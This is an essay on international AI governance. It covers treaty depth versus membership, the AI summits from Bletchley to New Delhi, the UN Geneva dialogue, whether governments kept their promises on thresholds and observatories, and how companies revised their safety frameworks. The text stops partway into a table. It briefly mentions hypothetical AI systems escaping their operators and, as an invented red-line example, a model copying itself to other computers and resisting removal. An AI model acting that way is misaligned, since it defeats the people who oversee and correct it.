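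The order of proposals can matter too. Suppose two states would both prefer either a strong rule or a weak one over none. If the strong rule comes up first, the reluctant state can reject it, knowing that the other will settle for the weak one. If the weak rule comes up first, the ambitious state can do the same to get the strong one. Yearly summits favour the reluctant state, since it can always wait for the next host's draft.

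### Why deep promises are harder to keep

Governments keep most of their treaty promises, but this may be mostly because they promised little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrated the problem with an invented story about a school district that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. A school board member finds that the orchestras make about as many mistakes as those in a rival district that kept its funding, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music, just as states can choose treaties that are easy to keep. Downs and his colleagues therefore measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

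They illustrated the problem with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if each country responds to cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. Even if cheating ended cooperation forever, the countries could sustain a cut of at most about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but in general deeper agreements need stronger penalties.

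Governments reached consensus on the Mediterranean Plan against sea pollution by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased. Governments did better with oil tankers. Until 1978 they limited how much oil a ship could discharge, and tankers released at least three times the legal amount. They then required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. A tanker without the right certificate could be detained at a cost of about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

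The tanker rule was deeper and easier to enforce, and it did not require a smaller membership. AI negotiators could look for similar rules. An official can check whether a company commissioned an outside test before selling a model, but would struggle to check whether it had developed the model "responsibly".

Downs and colleagues also suggested admitting only states that would rarely need to break the rules, so that the members could commit to more. They did not know whether states had to choose between deep commitments and wide membership.

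### Seven states and one rule

Whether a wider agreement must be weaker depends on who its members are, as an invented example shows. Seven states are negotiating a rule on testing AI models, with strictness measured from 0 to 10. State A will accept any rule up to 9. The limits for B, C, D, E, F and G are 8, 7, 6, 4, 2 and 1. Every member must follow the same rule, so each state that joins can weaken it for the rest.

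One way to score an agreement is to multiply the number of members by the strictness of the rule. Another is to multiply the strictness by the members' combined share of the world's computing power. In this example, G has 75% of that power, F has 15%, and the other five have 2% each. G's and F's shares match the UN panel's figures for the United States and China.

| Members | Strictest shared rule | States × strictness | Share of computing power | Share × strictness |
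|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 2% | 18 |
| A–B | 8 | 16 | 4% | 32 |
| A–C | 7 | 21 | 6% | 42 |
| A–D | 6 | 24 | 8% | 48 |
| A–E | 4 | 20 | 10% | 40 |
| A–F | 2 | 12 | 25% | 50 |
| A–G | 1 | 7 | 100% | 100 |

When each state counts equally, the club of four scores best, with 24 points against 7 for the agreement that includes everyone. Weighting states by computing power reverses the result, with 100 points for the full group and 48 for the club. Almost all of the difference comes from G and F. An agreement between just those two, at strictness 1, would score 90.

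The second score also shows where persuasion would achieve most. If the other states persuaded G to accept 2 instead of 1, all seven could adopt a rule of 2 and the score would double to 200. Persuading E to accept 6 instead of 4 would let five states adopt a rule of 6, but the score would be only 60.

But the full agreement's 100 points may overstate its effect. If G's own laws already require strictness 1, the agreement changes nothing in G. By the standard of Downs and his colleagues, G's 75 points should not count, which leaves 25 for the other six states and puts the club of four ahead again. The New Delhi declaration is an extreme case. Both of the largest AI powers endorsed it, but it required almost nothing, so its score would be close to zero even with full coverage.

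The value of a wider agreement also depends on the kind of danger. Adding up points makes sense if testing each model removes a little risk. It is misleading if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe that reaches everyone, because the club's strict rule would leave 92% of the computing power uncovered. For many present harms, a club of four could protect its own people without wider agreement. It could ban the sale of chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves, and enforce the ban on foreign companies that sell in its markets. Children in its member countries would be safer even if G did nothing. Governments that worry most about catastrophe therefore have more reason to accept a weak text to include the leading developers, while those that worry most about present harms can go ahead without them.

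### Can states avoid the choice?

The trade-off in the example depends heavily on the assumption that every member follows the same rule. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the trade-off disappears in a model where each member can accept a different level. If each of the seven states tested models as strictly as it was willing to, all seven could join without the reluctant ones weakening the others' commitments, and the weighted score would be 173.

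An AI agreement is well suited to giving countries different duties, because they do different things with AI. The United States could promise to test frontier models before release. A country without a frontier developer could promise to report incidents and share test results in its own languages. However, this solves only part of the problem, since G would still be promising just 1.

Evidence from treaties also casts doubt on a simple trade-off. Bernauer reports in *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* that countries do not appear to stay away from treaties that demand more, and that offers of assistance substantially increase participation. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that depth has several dimensions, so a single scale like the one from 0 to 10 is too crude. The orchestra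 problem applies here too, because the deepest proposals never enter the data. Governments rarely finish negotiating a treaty that they expect important countries to reject.

Negotiators have several other ways to get more depth without losing members:

- **Side payments:** Supporters can compensate a reluctant state, or win over its allies. Hovi and Sprinz describe how European governments compensated Britain's former partners in talks on pollution from large power plants. Britain was left isolated and eventually made concessions.
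- **Opt-outs:** A state can join without accepting every duty, as Italy did in Paris when it stayed out of the public-interest AI platform. This keeps the sentence strong for everyone else, but it is useless if the state that opts out is the one whose behaviour matters most.
- **A framework with protocols:** States first agree on general aims, then negotiate separate protocols with precise duties.
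- **A growing club:** A few willing states start with strict rules and admit others later. In the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a small coalition can grow large over time, while broad and shallow agreements are short-lived.

The last two take time. In AI, a protocol that takes five years to negotiate may cover systems that nobody uses any more.

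### What the Montreal Protocol did differently

The standard example of a success is the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments began with a framework, the Vienna Convention of 1985, which required them to take "appropriate measures" but set no targets. Two years later they agreed on the protocol, which set limits on named chemicals.

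When the protocol took effect in 1989, its members were only 29 states and the European Community, but Gilligan notes that they accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption.

Its members then pushed other countries to join by restricting trade in the chemicals with those that had not, and by offering poorer countries money for the transition. India had planned to expand its CFC production and at first refused to join. It signed in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and payments became available, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. A later OECD paper reports 163 ratifications.

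Barrett compares this with Kyoto in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009). He writes that a climate treaty has to get countries to join, comply and change their behaviour substantially, and that Kyoto's negotiators could improve one of these only by weakening another. After the United States withdrew, they eased the limits for Canada, Japan and Russia to keep them in. Canada still exceeded its emissions target by 28% and gave up trying to meet it. A country that missed its target was supposed to make larger cuts in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing a new target.

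Barrett acknowledges that the ozone problem was unusually easy. Replacing the chemicals cost little compared with the harm from the skin cancers this would prevent, and the companies that made the chemicals were best placed to sell the substitutes. By contrast, no company has a harmless substitute that does everything its customers want from a frontier model.

The trade restrictions would also be hard to copy without the United States and China. The ozone treaty's members could threaten outsiders because they made up most of the market. If a group of middle-sized countries refused to buy AI from non-members, it would cut itself off from most of the world's best models. The United States and China could use access to chips and models to draw others into a safety agreement, if they wanted one. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping suggests that some countries would see this as gatekeeping unless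 the offer included real help.

### Geneva: everyone invited, nothing negotiated

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is the broadest meeting so far. More than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by the civil society project CADE. But Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part, and the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives the co-chairs' figure of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries.

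Delegations did not negotiate a text. The General Assembly had designed the dialogue as a place to exchange views, as Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, explain, and had given it no new money from the UN's regular budget. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary instead. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw agreement emerging:

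- AI has great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Countries remain divided by their infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, so they need investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

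This list fits the preference for capacity-building that governments expressed in the UN consultation. It mentions risks in general, but the only specific danger it includes is harm to children. Nobody had to sign the summary, so no delegation could veto it. The list is still mild because the co-chairs were looking for what all 163 delegations shared, which produces much the same result as a veto.

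Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and his co-authors summarise called the meeting the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

Camelli and de Mooij had proposed that governments go further and use the first two sessions to prepare a framework with six annexes, including ones on testing frontier models, information integrity and access to infrastructure. If states could join the annexes separately, a government could start with the danger it cared about most. But nearly all states might sign the annex on access, while the leading developers' home countries skipped the one on testing.

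In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose beginning with the hardest part, a treaty that would require strict oversight of models above a training-compute threshold. A network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would leave out effects on jobs, inequality and the environment. It would be very deep, but by the second score in the seven-state example it would achieve little unless the United States joined.

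A looser idea came out of Geneva. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect existing initiatives and let smaller coalitions move ahead on shared problems, such as detecting deepfakes. Costa Rica suggested a 2027 target for shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that work across borders. Such standards could save companies from repeating tests in every market. But Chatham House accepts that this approach cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China.

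### The G7 agrees on children

Three weeks before the Geneva meeting, the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, held its summit in Évian, France. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. They committed to designing services with safety in mind from the start, adapting AI systems to the age of their users, and coordinating action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

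The G7 agreement at Évian included the United States and Britain, neither of which France had persuaded to sign its Paris declaration sixteen months earlier. A smaller group and a narrower subject made agreement possible, although we can't tell from the Évian summit which mattered more.

Tanner and colleagues note that the same leaders' texts did not mention a broader arrangement, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. It includes a voluntary system for companies to report how they manage risks, and officials had updated that system in May. Perhaps the leaders saw no need to repeat what their ministers had done, but their texts did address child safety.

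The Évian commitment to move from separate national rules towards a common framework among advanced economies could work against depth. Companies would find a common framework simpler, but a country with stricter rules might have to relax them to match its partners. Gilligan expects a trade-off in this situation because everyone has to adopt the same policy.

### Two clubs built for other purposes

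Neither of the clubs forming around the United States and China has safety as its main purpose, though they might be expected to go deeper on safety if small groups could.

At the Pax Silica summit in Washington in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which endorses a pro-growth approach. The partnership's founding declaration is a separate document with 24 signatories. The practical work concerns supply chains. The State Department plans three grants of between $1 million and $50 million for a platform to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama.

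China presents its World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to help countries build their own AI and close the "intelligence gap". Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said its 29 signatories include no Western countries and few African ones. Some thought the organization was for show, and that China had done more for other countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

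Unlike the summit declarations, both clubs offer their members a benefit. Many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, which gives Washington the kind of influence that the ozone club had over India. Washington could ask partners to adopt common tests in return for access, and Beijing could do the same with computing power. But each would probably see the other's tests as a trade weapon, and incompatible tests could make a shared safety standard harder to reach.

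The clubs also leave the largest gap in place. In the seven-state example, G and F, which together hold 90% of the computing power, would each lead a group of smaller states that excluded the other. The two groups could include most of the world without G and F promising each other anything. Tanner and his co-authors report scepticism that the UN would achieve much without American and Chinese cooperation on specific matters, such as how to respond to incidents involving open models.

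### Do agreements on a single harm hold better?

Barrett has long favoured dividing large problems, and *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases instead of one treaty on all emissions. Negotiators can then design each rule for one industry, and a dispute over one gas does not delay agreement on the others.

AI diplomacy offers some support for this idea. The talks in Évian led to commitments on child protection. The subject also appears among the areas of agreement in Geneva, where the UN Secretary-General proposed a pledge on children's safety. Governments that rank AI's dangers differently can all support child protection, because no country gains an advantage from AI-generated abuse images or has an economic reason to defend them.

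A narrow subject is not enough to secure wide agreement when states see an advantage at stake. Governments held their third summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its non-binding principles, which included human responsibility for weapons that use AI. The United States and China did not endorse them, although the United States had endorsed the text from the previous summit in 2024. A country that limits its own military AI worries that its rivals won't limit theirs. Protecting children doesn't raise this worry, because a country loses nothing if others fail to protect theirs.

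Loss of control and biological weapons fall between these cases. No government wants an AI system to escape its operators or help a terrorist start a pandemic, so governments share an interest in preventing both, as they do in protecting children. But the precautions could slow the companies and armed forces that each power wants to keep ahead, so these risks also resemble military AI. Negotiators might therefore make more progress on measures that would barely affect that competition, such as warning each other about a dangerous incident, than on training limits.

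It is too early to know whether the Évian commitments will hold. The ozone and tanker agreements lasted because members could detect and penalize violations, while the G7 leaders have so far promised only to coordinate. Negotiating each harm separately also makes it harder to trade concessions. A government that gives up something on frontier testing may want help with computing power in return, and it can only make that bargain if the same negotiation covers both. If every easy harm gets its own agreement, governments will have nothing left to offer each other when they negotiate over the hardest ones.

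## Did governments do what they had signed?

Even a weak agreement is worth something if governments act on it. But a list of what they did after each summit cannot settle whether the agreement mattered, because they would have done some of it anyway. A declaration probably shaped policy if four things are true:

1. Governments promised something specific enough for an outsider to check.
2. They, or an organisation working for them, then did it.
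3. The people who did it cited the promise.
4. Without the promise it would not have happened, or would have happened later or on a smaller scale.

The last condition is the hardest to check, because we can't observe what governments would have done without the 2024 Seoul summit. The best evidence is what officials had announced or paid for before the summit, and whether countries that signed nothing took the same steps as those that signed. Officials citing the promise is weaker evidence, because they also mention summits out of courtesy.

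### The scientific report: promised and delivered

The shared scientific report is the clearest success. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, proposed it a week before the Bletchley summit, and an edition has come out shortly before every summit since. Ministers in Seoul also resolved to work together on future reports, so the later editions kept that promise too. The OECD (2025) recorded that Yoshua Bengio presented a draft to an expert group in November 2024 and that the report was based on the Bletchley Declaration.

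Britain could have paid for its own report without a summit, but it would have struggled to persuade some thirty governments to nominate advisers. The UN's panel might eventually have provided a substitute, though its first report came out more than two years after the interim edition of the summit's report.

This promise was also easy to keep because Britain paid most of the cost, academics did the writing, and no government had to change a law.

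### Who founded a safety institute because of a summit?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. Several opened around the time of a summit, but their exact dates show that the summits deserve less credit for them than this suggests.

| Country | What happened | Relation to the summits |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Announced a taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into an institute that November | Taskforce came before Britain announced the Bletchley summit |
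| United States | Announced an institute on 1 November 2023 | First day of Bletchley |
| Japan | Opened an institute in February 2024 | Between Bletchley and Seoul |
| Canada | Announced an institute in April 2024, launched it in November | Announced before Seoul, launched after it |
| Singapore | Gave the role to an existing research centre in May 2024 | Around the time of Seoul |
| South Korea | Announced an institute in May 2024, opened it in November | Announced at its own summit |
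| France | Created an institute in January 2025 | Days before its own summit |
| Australia | Announced an institute in November 2025 | Nine months after Paris |

Ritchie and colleagues describe the British institute and the Bletchley summit as two parts of the same response to ChatGPT, so the summit did not cause the institute. The Canadian government announced the money for its own institute a month before the Seoul summit, though the launch date makes the institute look like a result of that summit. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) dates the launch to November 2024.

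The leaders in Seoul supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand such institutes, according to the text reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. China signed neither Seoul text but still presented its own counterpart to the institutes in February 2025. Governments evidently had reasons to found these bodies apart from the promise.

### The network

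The Seoul summit had more influence on the network that connects the institutes. There, the leaders of ten countries and the EU stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". Six months later, the institutes launched the network in San Francisco. Their mission statement, published in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), begins by "affirming and building on" the Seoul text.

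Some cooperation would have happened anyway, since Britain and the United States had agreed in April 2024 to test models together, but a network of ten members was less likely. Nine of the eleven Seoul signatories joined it, as did Kenya, which had signed only the ministers' statement. The other two signatories, Germany and Italy, did not join separately, although the EU is a member.

The members have since run joint tests of models and, in 2026, completed their first guidance on good practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this guidance, which covers how independent testers can choose a suitable benchmark, make results comparable, get a model to show its full abilities, and keep proper records. Individual members have also published advice. Canada's institute argues that testers should disclose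 their methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon. France's recommends that testers with little time or money first ask what decision their results will inform.

This work is useful because two laboratories that test the same model differently can reach opposite conclusions. But supporters once hoped for much more. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that the network and the summits could grow into an international agency that would set safeguards and monitor whether countries followed them. Two years later, the network advises on how to test a model but does not decide which results should stop a release.

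The institutes' names have changed as well. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in February 2025. That June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to resist foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. In December the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025), with Britain as its coordinator.

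The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a sign of "long-term priorities" and stresses that public trust helps people adopt AI. All ten members stayed, including the United States, which might have left if the name had still included "safety". In exchange, the members accepted a narrower purpose. The Seoul leaders had wanted to share information about models' risks and monitor safety incidents, and good measurement is only part of that.

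### The Seoul promise on thresholds

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU made the most precise safety promise of any summit. They planned "to identify thresholds at which the level of risk" from frontier AI would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, at which a developer has to take extra precautions. The ministers also planned to define the dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit nearly nine months later.

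The wording gave governments several ways to avoid acting. It expressed a plan and an ambition, and any proposals would only be for consideration. The publicity made the agreement sound firmer. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and the headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described them as setting "red lines".

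Much of the public work that followed was done through the OECD, which ran a public consultation and an expert survey between August and October 2024. The consultation drew 45 replies. For the survey, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements about four main types of threshold:

| Type | What triggers it | Invented example |
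|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The amount of calculation used to train a model | Any model above 10²⁶ operations needs a closer look |
| Capability | An ability that requires matching safeguards | A model that can find serious software flaws needs strict access controls |
| Risk | The probability and severity of harm | Less than a one-in-a-million chance a year of 1,000 deaths |
| Red line | An ability that no safeguard makes acceptable | A model that can copy itself to other computers and resist removal |

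The experts agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that a company should disclose when its model crosses one. They disagreed about how much weight to give training compute, how to justify a particular threshold, how many levels there should be, and what a company should do after its model crosses one, beyond reporting it.

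The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* urged governments to adopt interim thresholds in Paris and revise them later. The think tank argued that reasonable but imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than waiting.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit, the OECD and Britain's institute held a two-hour session on the subject at an engineering school outside Paris. The programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cites the ministers' ambition. Participants compared AI with aviation, where American regulators require that the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. If the world's airliners flew 100 million hours a year, a failure with exactly that probability would happen about once a decade:

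100,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.1 a year

Regulators can use such a figure because they have records of many flights and agree on what counts as an hour of flying. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent. A risk per conversation would mean little for a danger that arises once, when somebody steals the model. Someone at the session objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people in that industry began discussing thresholds.

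The session ended without proposals. Its summary, the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, lists open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. It concludes that the discussions "started this urgent process". Under the Seoul timetable, governments should have had proposals to consider by then.

The Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, does not mention thresholds. Transformer had pointed out the omission in the leaked draft. Twenty-one of the 27 countries that had made the promise endorsed the statement, as did the EU. It was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate when Schuett and colleagues published their full results in August 2025.

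Schuett and colleagues treat the Seoul texts as a sign of growing interest in thresholds, not its cause. But the OECD recorded that when some of them presented early results in November 2024, they pointed to the importance the Seoul summit had given the subject. The promise therefore probably encouraged the research, but it led to nothing more. The experts' disagreements might excuse governments for missing the deadline, but they don't explain why the Paris text omitted the subject, since governments could have set a new date in one sentence.

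By then, several companies had published their own thresholds, so a government that wanted to avoid the argument could leave the matter to them.

### The Paris observatories

In Paris, governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation. According to the IEA, its director, Fatih Birol, said at the summit that the observatory would open on 10 April 2025. The agency published a report that day, but the observatory did not open until June. It offers interactive data on data centres' electricity use by region and began with 20 case studies of AI in the energy industry, according to the launch announcement (IEA, 2025).

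The idea for the observatory was older than the summit. IEA's *Chair's Summary of the High-Level Roundtable on Energy & AI* records that governments and companies welcomed the idea on 5 December 2024. The agency had already set up a team on energy and AI that year. But the chair of the Paris summit also took part in that discussion and offered the summit as an occasion to take stock. The observatory would probably have appeared without the declaration, perhaps a few months later and with less attention.

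The signatories also recognised a need to learn more about AI and jobs through a network of observatories. Kumar (2026), in *AI@Work Labs*, reports that the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, and the OECD now run this voluntary network of public bodies, companies and non-profit groups. A conference in Paris in February 2026 included a session on the network's first year, according to the programme from Arborus (2026), a French organisation that promotes equality at work.

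Much of what the network connects existed before the summit. The ILO had already opened its own observatory on AI and work. Kumar's labs, a member network that studies workplaces up close, had been working together since February 2024, and most of the five founding labs are older. The summit linked these groups, which could matter if they start measuring the same things in the same way, because a French and a Brazilian study of automated shift planning are hard to compare when each defines "automated" differently. But Kumar's report for 2025 is mainly a review of other people's research and a survey of the five labs, so the results have yet to come.

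Neither observatory limits any harm directly. A government can use the data to plan power stations or retraining, or ignore them. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" when the draft leaked, but wanted stronger action against systemic risks.

### New Delhi: nothing to break

An outsider can check very little in the New Delhi declaration. Besides the charter on AI resources and the Trusted AI Commons, the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs mentions a Global AI Impact Commons, where countries can share successful uses of AI, but governments only take note of it. BABL AI's *New Delhi Declaration Unites 89 Countries Behind Global Vision* lists other initiatives, including a network of institutions that use AI in science, a platform for social empowerment and guides to workforce training.

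There is little public evidence so far of what these platforms have changed, though ten months is a short time. A shared library of tools can be useful without a binding promise behind it, but no signatory would break a commitment if every platform closed.

### Promises and results

| Promise | Action by December 2026 | Would it have happened anyway? | Link to the summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific report (Bletchley) | Interim edition and two full editions | Unlikely with so many governments involved | Strong |
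| Support for national institutes (Seoul) | Institutes in most network countries | Mostly yes; several came before the promise | Weak |
| Network of institutes (Seoul) | Launched in 2024; joint tests and first guidance | Partly, between Britain and the United States | Fairly strong |
| Proposals on thresholds (Seoul) | Survey, consultation and discussion; no agreed proposals | Probably some of the research | Moderate for the research, but the promise lapsed |
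| Energy observatory (Paris) | Open since June 2025 | Probably | Moderate |
| Jobs observatories (Paris) | Network running, few results yet | Its members yes, the network perhaps not | Moderate |
| Voluntary platforms (New Delhi) | Announced; effects unclear | Unknown | Too early to judge |

The promises governments kept were to write documents, take measurements or hold meetings. Setting thresholds would have required them to decide what level of danger is too high, and they stopped before doing so.

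### How do other summits compare?

Researchers at the University of Toronto have scored promises made at G7 summits since the 1990s, and now do the same for the G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Brazil. After each summit they choose a sample of important commitments and look for evidence of what each member did before the next one. A member gets +1 for keeping a promise, 0 for partial progress and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. They then convert the average to a percentage:

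percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

Over the years, G7 members have averaged scores of roughly 75% and G20 members roughly 70%. These averages overstate how many promises members fully kept, because partial progress counts as 50%. For example, members who fully kept 50 of 100 promises, made partial progress on 42 and failed on 8 would score 71%. Economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels applied a stricter measure to the economic promises made at the summits from 1975 to 1989 and found that governments had delivered about a third of what they promised.

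The AI summits would score highly on the Toronto scale. If the report, the network and the two observatories each score +1 and the thresholds score 0, the average is 0.8, or 90%. The comparison is rough because the Toronto researchers score each country separately. Such scores also don't measure whether a promise made a difference, so the energy observatory gets full marks although the IEA would probably have built it anyway. Governments can improve their record by promising less. The New Delhi platforms, for example, cannot lower the average because nobody promised anything.

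The G7 has sometimes arranged checks on whether its members keep their commitments. In 2024 they agreed on an action plan for AI at work and asked the ILO and OECD to report on each country's progress. The resulting compendium describes what governments have done without scoring them, but readers can still see if a government had nothing to report.

The AI summits have no equivalent. In Paris, governments wrote that they looked forward to following up on their commitments at later meetings, but they did not ask anyone to report on progress. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, promised in *Building Momentum*, published after the New Delhi summit, to track what governments and others had agreed at all four summits and how far they had carried it out. As an outside group, it has no power to make governments answer its questions, though it can embarrass them.

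### Did the summits only advertise earlier decisions?

A sceptic can explain most of the successes without giving the declarations any credit. Governments like to have something to announce at a summit, so they save up decisions they have already made. Britain set up its taskforce before it held a summit, and the IEA already had a plan for its observatory. The House of Lords had suggested holding a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, but no government organised one until ChatGPT had made AI a political priority. On this view, public alarm produced both the institutes and the declarations, and the declarations added little more than publicity.

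The sceptic is largely right about the national institutes, but a summit can also prompt an announcement made shortly before it. An official who wants money for an institute can tell the finance ministry that the prime minister needs something to announce at a summit in three weeks. France created its institute ten days before it hosted the Paris summit, and the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The scientific report has followed the summit calendar from the start, and its writers have met each deadline.

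A summit can be somewhat useful even if it only speeds up a decision that a government would have made anyway. If it leads an institute to open a year earlier, staff can test a year's worth of models that would otherwise have been released without government testing. Publicity can also help protect a project after the politicians who started it have left. Sunak lost office in July 2024, and his successor kept both the institute and the report.

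The thresholds are hard to reconcile with this defence, because they had a deadline, publicity and the backing of 27 governments. The deadline may have sped up the OECD's survey, which did not require governments to agree on anything, but the deadline could not make them settle a question they preferred to leave open. The next host also had other priorities.

If the summits help mainly by setting deadlines, the growing gaps between them are also a problem. Less than seven months passed between Bletchley and Seoul. The next two gaps were about nine months and a year, and the gap between New Delhi and Geneva will be sixteen months.

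## Did the company pledges and the scientific reports find their way into law?

The day before ministers in Seoul planned the thresholds that they never proposed, AI companies promised to set their own. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text. It contains three main promises:

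- Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and explain how it chose them.
- It would publish a safety framework, a policy on which abilities of a model it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear, before the Paris summit.
- "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

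The companies also said they would publicly announce and explain any change in their approach. All of these pledges were voluntary. Computer Weekly reported at the time that Yoshua Bengio thought they would need to be backed by formal regulation.

### Who published a framework?

Twelve of the 20 signatories have done so. The names in the table come from *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The dates come from Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026).

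| First framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| June and July 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| 3–17 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft), Cohere, Nvidia |
| None | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Seven companies published within 15 days of each other, around the time of the Paris summit, and Nvidia missed the deadline by less than a week. That timing is hard to explain without the pledge.

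The number of companies with a framework stopped growing after the deadline. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) counted twelve in December 2025 in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, and Zhu found the same number in September 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives a figure of twelve, but for companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. These may not be exactly the same companies, because Zhu lists no 2025 version from Naver or Magic.

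The eight signatories without a framework include all three Chinese companies and Mistral, a French company that missed a deadline set for the Paris summit. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

### What the frameworks contain, and how they change

A company can publish a framework without including what it promised in Seoul. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's comparison of twelve frameworks. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had them for halting development. So fewer than half of the 20 signatories have kept the promise about thresholds.

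The thresholds are also hard to compare. OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks depend on what a model can do, such as attacking well-defended targets from start to finish. Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm a model is likely to cause, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's. Anthropic never settled on a threshold for cyberattacks and dropped the category from its framework in February 2026, though it still tests for such abilities.

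Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, one commitment at a time. The companies changed 306 existing commitments in substance, and they weakened, removed or relocated 230 of these (75%). They also added 173 new commitments.

In eight revisions for which companies gave some explanation, the explanations left out 30% of the changes and described another 34% too vaguely to show what had changed. xAI explained none of its revisions. The companies had promised "public updates" in Seoul, but they were more open about commitments they had strengthened than about those they had weakened. Language models did much of the coding for the study and only Zhu checked it by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but further runs with other models gave similar totals.

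Some of the weakening affects the promise not to deploy. Meta's first framework ruled out releasing a high-risk model. Since April 2026, Meta has allowed itself to release one after safeguards have reduced the risk. This change is still consistent with the Seoul text.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision is harder to reconcile with it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. A company that pauses may achieve little if its competitors carry on. This is a serious argument, but it is at least as good a reason for a rule that binds every developer as for abandoning the promise.

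### Four legal descendants

The European Union and three American states have since given safety frameworks legal force.

| Instrument | What it asks of large developers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
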